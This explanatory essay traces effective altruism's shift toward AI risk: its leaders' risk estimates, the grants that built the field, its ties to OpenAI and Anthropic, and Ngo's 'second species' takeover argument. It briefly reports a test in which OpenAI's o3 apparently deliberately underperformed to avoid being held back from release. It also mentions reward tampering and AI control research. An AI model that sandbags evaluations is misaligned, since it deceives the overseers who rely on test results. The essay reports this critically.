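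That was enough for him to make AI a priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained that his biggest doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so far in advance. He now thought researchers could already study some of the problems, such as how to stop a system that learns from rewards from tampering with the sensor that reports them. Still, he expected AI to do more good than harm, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident did not have "a high overall likelihood". He had come to see work on reducing AI's risks as a good bet for a philanthropist, which is a much weaker claim than that AI will probably destroy us.

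Karnofsky's reversal is only modest evidence that the danger is real. He was right that experts' silence had told him little, but their lack of a good counterargument doesn't show that the risk is large. His forecast relied heavily on conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were close friends of his from GiveWell and effective altruism. Amodei now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. He thought his changing social circle had played only a minor part, but he listed the danger of an echo chamber among his reservations.

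Open Philanthropy tried to guard against this by asking 35 AI researchers to talk, and it made a particular effort to find sceptics. By the time Karnofsky wrote, it had held 25 of these conversations and met fewer strong sceptics than expected. But he most needed to hear from a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical, and they declined.

### Ord's one in ten

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate in *The Precipice* started from a view he attributed to experts in general, that AI had about a 1 in 2 chance of outperforming humans at almost every task in the coming century. The two figures imply about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord warned readers his numbers were meant to show only the right order of magnitude. He thought that even a 1 in 100 risk would make AI a key global priority.

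In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed what had changed in the four years since his book. The book had focused on agents, like the systems that had learned to win at Go. The leading systems were now language models, which learn by predicting the next word in human writing and are not inherently agents. Ord said the scenario in his book therefore no longer directly applied, and that it might be possible to build a safe AGI that wasn't an agent and use it to help control others. Karnofsky had suggested something similar in 2012.

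Language models had also been trained on an enormous amount of writing about human values. Ord thought the challenge was now to make AI care about ethics, rather than to give it enough information about the subject. But he feared that Microsoft and Google, which were now racing each other, would cut corners on safety. He called the picture mixed and said that none of his estimates had changed very much.

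Then developers began to turn language models into agents. In the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord explained that they were using reinforcement learning to make the models better at mathematics and programming, and that this also taught the models to pursue goals. He described tests in which OpenAI's o3 model learned that a high score might prevent its release, and deliberately did badly. In his book, he had called AI the most speculative of the major risks. He now considered it less speculative, though he still thought that giving AI the right aims might not be so hard.

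Karnofsky's reason for giving up on tool AI in 2016 looks fairly good. Language models were something like tools for a few years, but companies wanted systems that could carry out tasks, and reinforcement learning gave them a way to build such systems.

Ord has since become more definite about what to do. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that he wanted a moratorium on superintelligence. He pointed out that even a 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. His median date for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% confidence interval ran from about three years away to more than a century away.

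### MacAskill's turn to AGI

MacAskill started with global poverty, and his first book, *Doing Good Better*, was largely about how to choose charities and careers. He moved on to the long-run future in *What We Owe the Future*, where he treated AI as one danger among several. In an endnote, he put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 3% this century.

Lifland, whose comparison of AI with bed nets appears above, thought this was too low. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, he also worried that the book would mislead newcomers, who might join the movement because of it and then discover that most people there thought AI was the top priority for anyone who cared about the long-run future.

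MacAskill has since made AI his main subject. He told 80,000 Hours that he now works on "AGI preparedness", which starts from the possibility that human-level AI will arrive within the next few years and then produce a century's worth of technological change in a decade. He looks for neglected problems this would cause that might be about as important as AI takeover. One is how humans could live alongside trillions of AI beings more capable than themselves. He said he was a moral philosopher and had no clue what a good society of that kind would look like.

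He seems to have made this change because AGI looked closer and he saw more ways for its arrival to go badly. He doesn't seem to have come to think takeover much more likely. When he spoke to Mounk, he put the chance that humans lose control of AI and suffer mass harm between 1% and 10%, a range that includes his earlier 3%. He still supports his earlier cause, and in the same conversation he recommended GiveWell to listeners who wanted to help people in poor countries.

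80,000 Hours, which he co-founded, had published almost the same range in 2017 for the chance of AI causing "a severe, even existential catastrophe" within 100 years. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that it was too low, because over 80% of specialists in the field put the risk above 10%. That figure may be right, but people who already think AI is very dangerous are more likely to specialise in studying the danger.

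### Singer's reservations

Singer takes extinction seriously, and in 2013 he wrote an essay with Beckstead and Matt Wage that argued for doing more to prevent it. But he never made it his top priority, and in his 2021 column *The Hinge of History*, he warned against making it humanity's overriding concern. He argued that present suffering seems almost insignificant when compared with the loss of the entire future, so you could justify almost anything that improved our chances of survival. His example was Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history, which Lenin and Stalin used to justify their crimes.

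He preferred to help people escape poverty and get an education. He argued that this is about as likely as anything else to make the future better if we live at a turning point in history, and that it will still have been good to do if we don't.

Singer's warning applies mainly to people who rank causes by counting enormous numbers of future lives. It applies less to Karnofsky, who wanted to work on AI and still defended donations to GiveWell's charities. Singer's claim about education is also doubtful if AGI is near. A girl who starts school this year won't finish until the late 2030s, around Ord's median date for transformative AI, and her education will have done little by then to make AI safer. Singer's other point was that education would be good for the girl herself, and that remains true.

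### The founders' estimates

Karnofsky made another forecast in 2021, in a series of blog posts called *The Most Important Century*. Like his 2016 forecast, it is about when transformative AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be.

| Who | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2012 | Disaster, if the Singularity Institute builds and switches on an AI it believes to be Friendly | Over 90% |
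| Karnofsky | 2016 | Transformative AI arrives within 20 years | At least 10% |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI arrives by 2036 | Over 10% |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI arrives by 2060 | About 50% |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI arrives by 2100 | About two thirds |
| Ord | 2020 | Unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years | 1 in 10 |
| Ord | 2024 | The same | Not moved far |
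| Ord, to Wiblin | 2026 | Transformative AI arrives by 2038 | 50% |
| MacAskill | 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over this century | About 3% |
| MacAskill, to Mounk | After 2022 | Humans lose control of AI and suffer mass harm | More than 1%, less than 10% |

Karnofsky in 2016 and Ord in 2020 both gave a figure of 10%, but for very different events. Karnofsky was forecasting the arrival of transformative AI by 2036, which could be wonderful, whereas Ord was forecasting a catastrophe. Multiplying Karnofsky's 10% by the 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe that Ord's figures imply gives a rough estimate of 2% for the chance of a catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2036.

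Even the estimates of harm are for different events. A loss of control that killed millions of people could fall short of an existential catastrophe, and an AI takeover could be one even if nobody died. Forecasters may also make different assumptions about precautions. In 2016, Karnofsky judged that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, but he assumed that people would take measures to prevent one.

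Ord's 10% and MacAskill's 3% are the most comparable estimates, because both concern misaligned AI over roughly a century. Ord's estimate is about three times MacAskill's, but Ord meant only to give the order of magnitude, so the gap is too small to show that they seriously disagree.

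## What the movement's money and people built

Karnofsky's change of mind mattered more than most people's because he was advising Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a couple with billions of dollars to give away. When Open Philanthropy began using their money to fund work on AI risk in 2015, it had little competition from other donors and few people to give the money to. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Open Philanthropy therefore concentrated on building institutions and training future experts.

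### How grants produced a field

One early recipient was Yudkowsky's institute, which Karnofsky had told donors to avoid in 2012. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, despite having strong reservations about its research and finding the technical quality hard to judge. The next grant, in 2017, was for $3.75 million over three years.

Universities got larger sums. Stuart Russell opened a centre at Berkeley in 2016 with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019 with $55 million. Its first director, Jason Matheny, moved to the White House in 2021 and then became head of RAND, a large policy research institute.

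Some of the smallest grants went to projects that grew the most. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes a summer programme that some Stanford students ran as a side project. It received $250,000 in 2019 and had five fellows in its first cohort, with no permanent full-time staff. Now called MATS, it pairs young researchers with experienced mentors, takes around 100 people at a time and accepts 4–7% of applicants.

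Recruits often hear about the field from 80,000 Hours, which also lists jobs. They might then take a course from BlueDot Impact, which had trained more than 4,500 people by late 2025, and apply to MATS, another training programme. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that graduates of both work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the United Nations and the British government's AI institute. Open Philanthropy funded all three organisations, so the same donors could support a student from first reading about AI risk to getting a job in the field.

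Redwood Research, a small laboratory that Open Philanthropy supported, developed "AI control", the design of safeguards that still work if an AI system tries to get around them. The British institute now works on this too. Another grant paid for Cybench, which tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Evaluators now use it on new models before companies release them.

MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. This shows that the field hires MATS alumni, but not how many of them would otherwise be doing something else. Applicants already want to work in the field, and MATS rejects more than nine in ten of them, so it can choose people who would probably have found a job there anyway.

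### How much money

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown very quickly:

| Period | Commitments to AI safety | Share of all its giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2024 (outside estimate) | $336 million | 12% |
| 2024 | $168 million | About a quarter |
| 2025 | $351 million | About a third |
| 2026 (expected) | Over $1 billion | Not yet known |

The first row is a LessWrong user's estimate, which Longterm Wiki repeats. The other amounts are from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. They cover technical research, security and field-building, and may leave out some AI policy grants. The 2024 and 2025 shares are rough calculations from Berger's statement that total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion. The first row uses a different count, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI's share rose, but AI has clearly gone from a minor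 part of the budget to a major one.

In March 2026, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving might not dramatically increase its AI funding that year, but in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood is to get more than $70 million over two years. Twelve days after first talking to the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, got $10 million to start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

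Coefficient Giving is hurrying because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well.

The same reasoning has led the movement's largest funder to spend more on malaria. It had called its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 a one-off surge, but on 30 November *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced a further $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria. The funder therefore expects to commit roughly as much to AI as to GiveWell's programmes in 2026. The two GiveWell commitments, which total $4.5 billion, are evidence against the claim that effective altruism has abandoned the poor for AI.

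The field's reliance on one funder is a more serious problem, because that funder's mistakes can hold back the whole field. In 2025, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. As an example, it said that technical safety research had become easier to do as AI systems improved, but that it had been slow to fund more of this research and had to catch up.

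David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI and a political opponent of the movement, has argued that a few wealthy donors manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced over $1 billion to Moskovitz and three other donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried (Fortune, 2025).

### The FTX collapse

For most of 2022, the movement seemed to have found a second great fortune. Bankman-Fried was a student when MacAskill met him and encouraged him to earn a lot of money to give away. He later founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and in February 2022 its foundation launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, Karnofsky's former housemate, ran the fund, and MacAskill was an adviser. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and by the end of June it had committed $132 million, some of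 it to AI safety.

FTX went bankrupt that November, after customers tried to withdraw their money and the exchange didn't have it. The Future Fund's staff resigned. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Some charities had hired people expecting grants that never arrived. Others received grants but then faced demands to return the money because it might have belonged to FTX's customers. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to long-term causes while it decided what to fund with the remaining money. FTX's collapse made the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna and did lasting damage to the movement's reputation.

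FTX had also put $500 million into a young AI company called Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay its creditors.

### The grant to OpenAI

The movement was involved with AI companies by March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory a little over a year old. Karnofsky joined the board, where he and one other member were to oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI.

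Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million even though OpenAI already had wealthy backers. It said the case for the grant depended on the partnership, and above all on the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. Readers quoted that explanation in the discussion of Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). One of them wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if the grant had really paid for a good safety programme, but that Open Philanthropy's explanation would then be a gross misrepresentation.

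The influence is hard to measure because nobody knows what the board would have done without Karnofsky. During his time on it, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined later that year. In November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The board had the legal power to remove him, but investors opposed the decision and almost all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

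### Anthropic's founding and its ties to the movement

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021 to build advanced AI more safely. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had known Dario since they were doctoral students. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Kaplan recalls a car journey when the two discussed which charities did the most good.

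Much of Anthropic's early money came from people close to the movement. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype and had long donated to Yudkowsky's institute, led its first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also took part, though Schmidt was not an effective altruist. Bankman-Fried led the second round, of $580 million, in 2022. Amazon and Google then invested billions, but by that time the company had a product to show them.

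Anthropic's personal ties to the movement go well beyond its investors. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of its safety policy. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists other ties. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who was once married to MacAskill, have all signed Giving What We Can's pledge. Ben Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, explained in a 2019 post why he identified as an effective altruist. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

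The Amodeis have nevertheless distanced themselves from the movement. Thirty people are also a tiny part of the company's current staff of about 5,300, but the ties are strongest among the founders and early staff, who own most of the employee-held shares.

### What the pledges are worth

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth from the company. The value of that promise tripled in 2026:

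| Date in 2026 | How the shares were valued | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| March | $380 billion company valuation | $37.8 billion |
| October | Latest private share price | Nearly $80 billion |
| 18 November | $83 offering price | $112 billion |

The first figure is from Transformer and the second from Sataua (2026), *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The third is 14 times the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014.

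*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains why this money shouldn't be counted yet. Anthropic told investors that the pledges were not legally binding, and the founders haven't decided how much to give, when, or to whom. Most of their shares are also locked up. They can sell some after about 180 days but may have to wait up to a year to sell the rest.

The employees' donations are more definite. About half the staff take part in a matching scheme, in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer employees. At $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion, which Anthropic would match with roughly $53 billion. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some have also put shares into donor-advised funds, which let donors take a tax deduction immediately and choose the charities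 later, with no deadline.

Anthropic has separately put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. The company controls the fund and hasn't announced when it will pay anything out, so it now looks too simple to treat the coming wealth as largely the movement's, as The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* did in August, before the company listed its shares. Anthropic's recent gifts don't follow the movement's rankings either. The first $500,000 of a $50 million commitment to charities around San Francisco went to a food bank, two organisations that help homeless people, and a firefighters' toy programme.

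Singer hopes much of the employees' money will go to people in extreme poverty, and told AsiaOne that this was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. Others expect it to go to AI safety groups, some of which would then assess the company that made their donors rich.

The prospect of this money has already changed how people give. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, argued in December 2025 that if billions would soon reach the charities he cared about, his own donations would do more good now than later. Coefficient Giving sped up its spending for the same reason.

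### Whether the movement sped up the race

Effective altruists helped start two of the leading AI companies, which seems at odds with their aim of preventing the disaster they think AI could cause.

Warning that a technology could transform the world also advertises it, and this was happening with AI before the effective altruism movement began. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* recounts that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and that Thiel became their first investor. DeepMind was the first company with the stated mission of building AGI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting many people interested in it.

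The charge over OpenAI is more direct. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, and Good Ventures acknowledged at the time that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. The grant was less than a quarter of the non-profit's total donations, which OpenAI later put at more than $130 million. But Microsoft paid for the models that set off the race, and they cost far more than that. The grant probably helped OpenAI more by improving its reputation among people worried about safety, some of whom went to work there. Dario Amodei led much of the research behind GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, before he left.

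The movement played a larger role in Anthropic. Its members and their friends supplied founders, early employees and most of the early capital for the company, which investors valued at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026. Anthropic has put strong competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google, which surely makes it harder for either to slow down.

Anthropic's defenders reply that somebody was going to build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for careful developers to lead than careless ones. They argue that a leading company can do safety research on the most capable models, show its rivals which precautions are practical, and speak to governments with more authority than an outsider. There is some evidence for the claim about rivals. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies.

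An invented example shows what the reply has to establish. Suppose that without a careful developer the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A careful company joins the race. It has a one in three chance of being the first to build a superintelligence, and if it is first, the risk is only half as great. The overall risk falls to

(2/3 × 10%) + (1/3 × 5%) = 8.3%

But suppose the extra competition makes everyone hurry, so that the risk from the other companies rises to 12% and the careful company's to 6%. Then the overall risk is

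(2/3 × 12%) + (1/3 × 6%) = 10%

and the careful company has achieved nothing. If the competition raised the risk any further, it would have done harm. So it isn't enough for Anthropic to be safer than its rivals. It has to be safer by enough to make up for the pressure it puts on them.

The events of 2022 support both sides. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude that spring but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and the boom began. This is evidence that one company's restraint doesn't stop a race, as Anthropic's defenders say. But Anthropic released Claude the following March and has competed hard ever since, which is evidence that competition also weakens restraint. Transformer quotes Karnofsky arguing in 2026 for "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", which is a good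 description of what a company in a race can offer. If safety requires slowing down, a careful competitor will be much less useful than its founders hoped.

The companies would probably have existed in some form without the movement. Elon Musk and Altman had their own reasons for founding OpenAI, and the people who left it to start Anthropic were talented enough to attract other investors. The movement seems likely to have sped up the AI race somewhat, but calling it the cause would be an overstatement.

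### How much of the worry the movement caused

Many of the ideas that made people worry about AI came from outside the movement, though its critics and its fundraisers both have reasons to exaggerate its role. Campos and Schiff credit Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's institutes with most of the early influential articles and with popularising terms such as "alignment" and "corrigibility", which means that an AI system lets people correct it.

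Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best evidence that people could reach the same worry without the movement. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. He had thought that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away, but changed his mind after seeing what language models could do. He was particularly struck by how digital systems share knowledge. A thousand copies of one model can each train on different data and then pool what they have learned, while people can share what they learn only slowly, by talking and writing.

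Bengio came to fear AI in the months after ChatGPT came out, because of the technology itself. Open Philanthropy had given $2.4 million to safety research at Montreal universities in 2017, most of it to Bengio and his colleagues. He changed his mind six years after that grant, so the money alone doesn't explain the change.

But the movement helped them to be heard. In May 2023, Hinton and Bengio headed the list of people who signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, with funding from Open Philanthropy. When journalists and ministers then wanted to know what could be done, they found researchers, tests and policy proposals that the movement's donors had been funding since 2015.

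The movement probably contributed most between 2015 and 2022, when few others would pay for work on AI risk. Without it, ChatGPT would still have alarmed some prominent scientists, but they would have found far fewer specialists to turn to.

### The dispute over narrowing to AI

As AI took up more of the movement's attention, some members began to ask how much of its other work would remain. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus mostly on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI might arrive by 2030, which would leave little time to prepare. It kept its older advice on other problems online but planned to update and promote it much less.

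80,000 Hours' focus on AI worried people who had discovered effective altruism through the organisation and then chosen to work on other causes. A student who would make an excellent malaria researcher might now find little except AI on its site and leave. 80,000 Hours could answer that other groups give broader advice, and that an organisation that believes AGI is close should act on that belief. The Centre for Effective Altruism, by contrast, says it will promote the movement's principles rather than any one cause.

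*The soul of EA is in trouble*, a 2025 essay, criticizes a wider trend in which many people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. They feel that the movement's ideas led them to the right problem and are no longer useful. According to the essay, people who stop asking how to do the most good may come to care about their careers and allies instead, and may not notice when their work stops helping.

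Karnofsky rejected AI as a cause in 2012 but adopted it by 2016 because he kept comparing it with the alternatives. Someone has to be equally willing to drop it if another cause looks better. The movement's usual method gives a reason to check. If returns diminish logarithmically and total spending on AI safety has risen sixfold since 2024, as Coefficient Giving's has, an extra dollar now solves about a sixth as much of the problem as it did then. AI could still come first, because the danger may be closer and the research easier, but neglect is a much weaker reason to prioritize it than when MacAskill and others first made that argument.

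In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, also from 2025, MacAskill instead argues that the movement should take on the whole task of making the transition to a world with AGI go well. He doesn't want it to fade away now that AI safety is a field of its own, or to retreat to its original causes. Besides preventing AI takeover, the task would include stopping people from using AI to seize power, working out whether AI systems can suffer, and deciding who should control resources in space. He argues that these problems need people willing to think about unfamiliar moral questions, and that the movement still has many such people. He also criticises members who have become so anxious about public relations that they avoid mentioning effective altruism at all.

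Under his proposal, members would still compare problems, but most of the comparisons would be about AI. A member who thinks that AGI is 50 years away, or that caged chickens matter most, would have reason to feel like an outsider. The funders have moved in a similar direction. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced a new name for its AI programme, "Navigating Transformative AI", to reflect a broader aim, though the vast majority of the programme's grants still went to reducing catastrophic risks.

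Ordinary members have been slower than the organisations in shifting their focus to AI. Rethink Priorities, a research group that surveys the movement, found in 2019 and 2020 that global poverty was still the most popular cause, while the most engaged members leaned more towards AI and other long-term risks. Those surveys predate ChatGPT, and opinion has probably moved towards AI since. Donations have moved less, and Giving What We Can's pledgers still favour global health.

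## The argument that AI would be a second species

People who work on AI risk often explain it by comparing AI systems with a species more intelligent than ours. They don't all call AI a species, and their versions of the comparison rest on different assumptions.

### Who said what

Bostrom began *Superintelligence* (2014) by noting that gorillas are far stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. A 2018 count, for example, found just over 1,000 mountain gorillas, up from about 680 a decade earlier, mainly because people had chosen to protect them. Bostrom argued that our fate would similarly depend on machines that surpassed us in general intelligence.

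In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell called the comparison "the gorilla problem". The problem is whether humans can keep their power and independence in a world with much more intelligent machines. Ord argued in *The Precipice* that if we built AI that surpassed us in almost every domain, we would no longer be the most intelligent beings on Earth. He added that without a very good plan for keeping control, we should expect to stop being the most powerful species too.

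Ord uses the word "species" for humanity, not AI. MacAskill told Mounk that we are "potentially creating a new sort of life", but he was talking about whether AI systems might be conscious and whether we might mistreat them, not about competition. Karnofsky's main argument is about how large a population of AI systems could become.

Ngo named the second species argument and also gave the most careful version of it, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He had been a research engineer at DeepMind and thought the existing arguments were either outdated or scattered. Even he put "species" in quotation marks when he warned that humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth.

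In *Gentleness and the artificial other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) reduced the argument to the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He called this "very far from airtight logic", but he often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, used the word "species" more literally when he spoke to a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026) records him saying that robots much smarter than humans could build factories and make new robots. Because they could make more of themselves, he said, "they check off the definition of being a species". He suggested that the members visit a zoo and notice which species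 was in the cages. The phrase "new species" came from another witness, the machine learning professor David Krueger, who was referring to Tegmark's remarks.

Nobody has built robots that can make more robots without human help, but Ngo's argument doesn't depend on reproduction.

### Ngo's four premises

Ngo claims that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all of the following will happen:

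1. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, he ranked these claims by his confidence in each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He was most confident that AI will be much more intelligent than humans, then that such systems would gain control, then that their goals would conflict with ours. He was least confident that they would pursue large-scale goals.

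Ngo didn't give numbers, but some invented ones that fit his ranking show how the doubts add up. Suppose the premises have probabilities of 90%, 60%, 70% and 80%, in the order of the list. The chance that all four are true is

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.30

You could therefore find every premise more likely than not and still think the whole argument is probably wrong. But you would also think there was a 30% chance of humanity losing control of its future, which is still a serious risk. Carlsmith did this kind of calculation in a 2021 report. He split the argument into six steps and estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%.

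Ngo used an example from Russell to distinguish how likely the argument is to be right from how seriously to take it. In the example, a message from space announces that aliens will land on Earth in the next century. The message might be a hoax and the aliens might be friendly, but we should still put a lot of effort into preparing. Ngo rejected, however, the claim that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%, partly because a chance that low would probably mean the field's basic concepts were confused.

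His main worry about his own reasoning was that he might have treated AI systems too much like people, especially when he discussed their goals. He thought this was hard to avoid. We expect AGI to matter because intelligence mattered so much in human history, but humans also had a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", and he thought they would have got nowhere without it. This is a weakness in the comparison with animals. High intelligence and a strong drive arrived together in the one case we know of, so we can't learn from it what intelligence would do without the drive.

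### MacAskill's comments on the draft

MacAskill read Ngo's draft, and Ngo's *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* reproduces their exchange. MacAskill's biggest worry was that Ngo had spent a lot of time defending something few people would dispute. MacAskill wrote that if technology keeps advancing, history will at some point become mainly the story of what AI systems do, and the result will probably not be what his readers want. He called this "pretty uncontroversial" and thought it was reason enough for far more people to be thinking about AI.

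But MacAskill thought that anyone deciding whether to work on AI rather than another cause needed a much stronger claim. The change would have to come within our lifetimes and happen fast. People would have to be able to influence it now in ways that last a very long time. In the classic versions of the argument, one AI agent would also end up with more power than all others combined, and the right response would be to give AI systems the same goals as their designers. He called each of these additions highly controversial.

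Ngo agreed that he was defending the weaker claim, but didn't think it was obvious. Some people expect AI systems to have no goals other than their users' goals. Others expect humans to keep enough power to remain the main influence on the future, even if some AI systems have goals we dislike. Others think it will be easy to give AI the right goals. And some think a future we didn't choose could still be acceptable to us, much as our society might be to our great-great-grandparents.

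MacAskill's distinction matters a great deal to donors, because an AI-driven world that arrives in 500 years is no reason to take money away from fighting malaria now. But the claim about timing has become much less controversial since 2020. MacAskill told Mounk that extraordinarily powerful AI would take longer than the few years people at the AI companies expect, but he also pointed out that forecasters with good records expect AI to match or exceed humans in essentially all cognitive domains in the early 2030s. The idea of a single all-powerful agent looks weaker now that several companies have models of similar ability. Ngo didn't rely on that idea, and he didn't want his argument to depend on a very fast change either.

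### Whether AI will be much more intelligent than humans

One objection to Ngo's first premise is that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so it makes no sense to say that a machine has more of it than a person. In Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview, Ngo answered with a parody paper about "supersized machines". Size includes height, weight and width, and nobody can say exactly how to combine them. By the same reasoning, no machine could be bigger than a human, yet an oil tanker clearly is. Ngo hopes that a precise theory of intelligence will come later, as a precise theory of energy came after steam engines.

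He also described three signs of general intelligence: handling a wide range of tasks, learning a new task from a few examples, and acting coherently over weeks or months. These signs are useful for judging recent progress.

AI has made the most progress in the range of tasks it can do. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told the House of Commons committee that when he helped found the institute ten years earlier, the idea of AI proving new theorems, writing complex code or passing nearly any exam was "a total fantasy". By December 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

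AI models have also improved at long tasks. They can often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they are still well short of running a project for months. They also need far more text to learn from than a child does. Developers train them on trillions of words, while a child learns to talk from tens of millions. Once trained, though, they can often pick up a new task from a few examples.

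Confident predictions about what AI can't do have often been wrong. MacAskill gave Mounk the example of Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," a person knows at once that "it" is the trophy. Sceptics wrongly thought AI would lack this kind of common sense for a long time.

Even AI that was no more insightful than the best humans could have a huge advantage in speed. Ngo asked Filan to imagine 10,000 of the world's best scientists and engineers thinking 1,000 times faster than normal, with computers sped up to match, so that each did a thousand years of thinking in one year. Ngo admitted that they would find it much harder to interact with the outside world. A cell culture that takes two weeks to grow would seem to them to take almost 40 years. Mathematicians don't have to wait for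 experiments, which may help explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

Ngo was right to be most confident in this premise. As of December 2026, AI already surpasses humans at intellectual work so often that it would be strange to insist it can't. It is less clear how soon AI will surpass us at work that depends on slow experiments, physical skill or many months of judgement.

### Intelligence, culture and control

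Gorillas lost control of their future to humanity collectively, rather than to one clever human. A person who grew up alone in the forest, with no language or tools, would have been no threat to them. In *The Precipice*, Ord similarly traces humanity's power to how people cooperate and pass on what they learn across generations.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that culture explains much more of our success than raw brainpower does. One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died of hunger in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they had not grown up learning how to find and prepare the local food. The Yandruwandha took in a third explorer, John King, and he survived.

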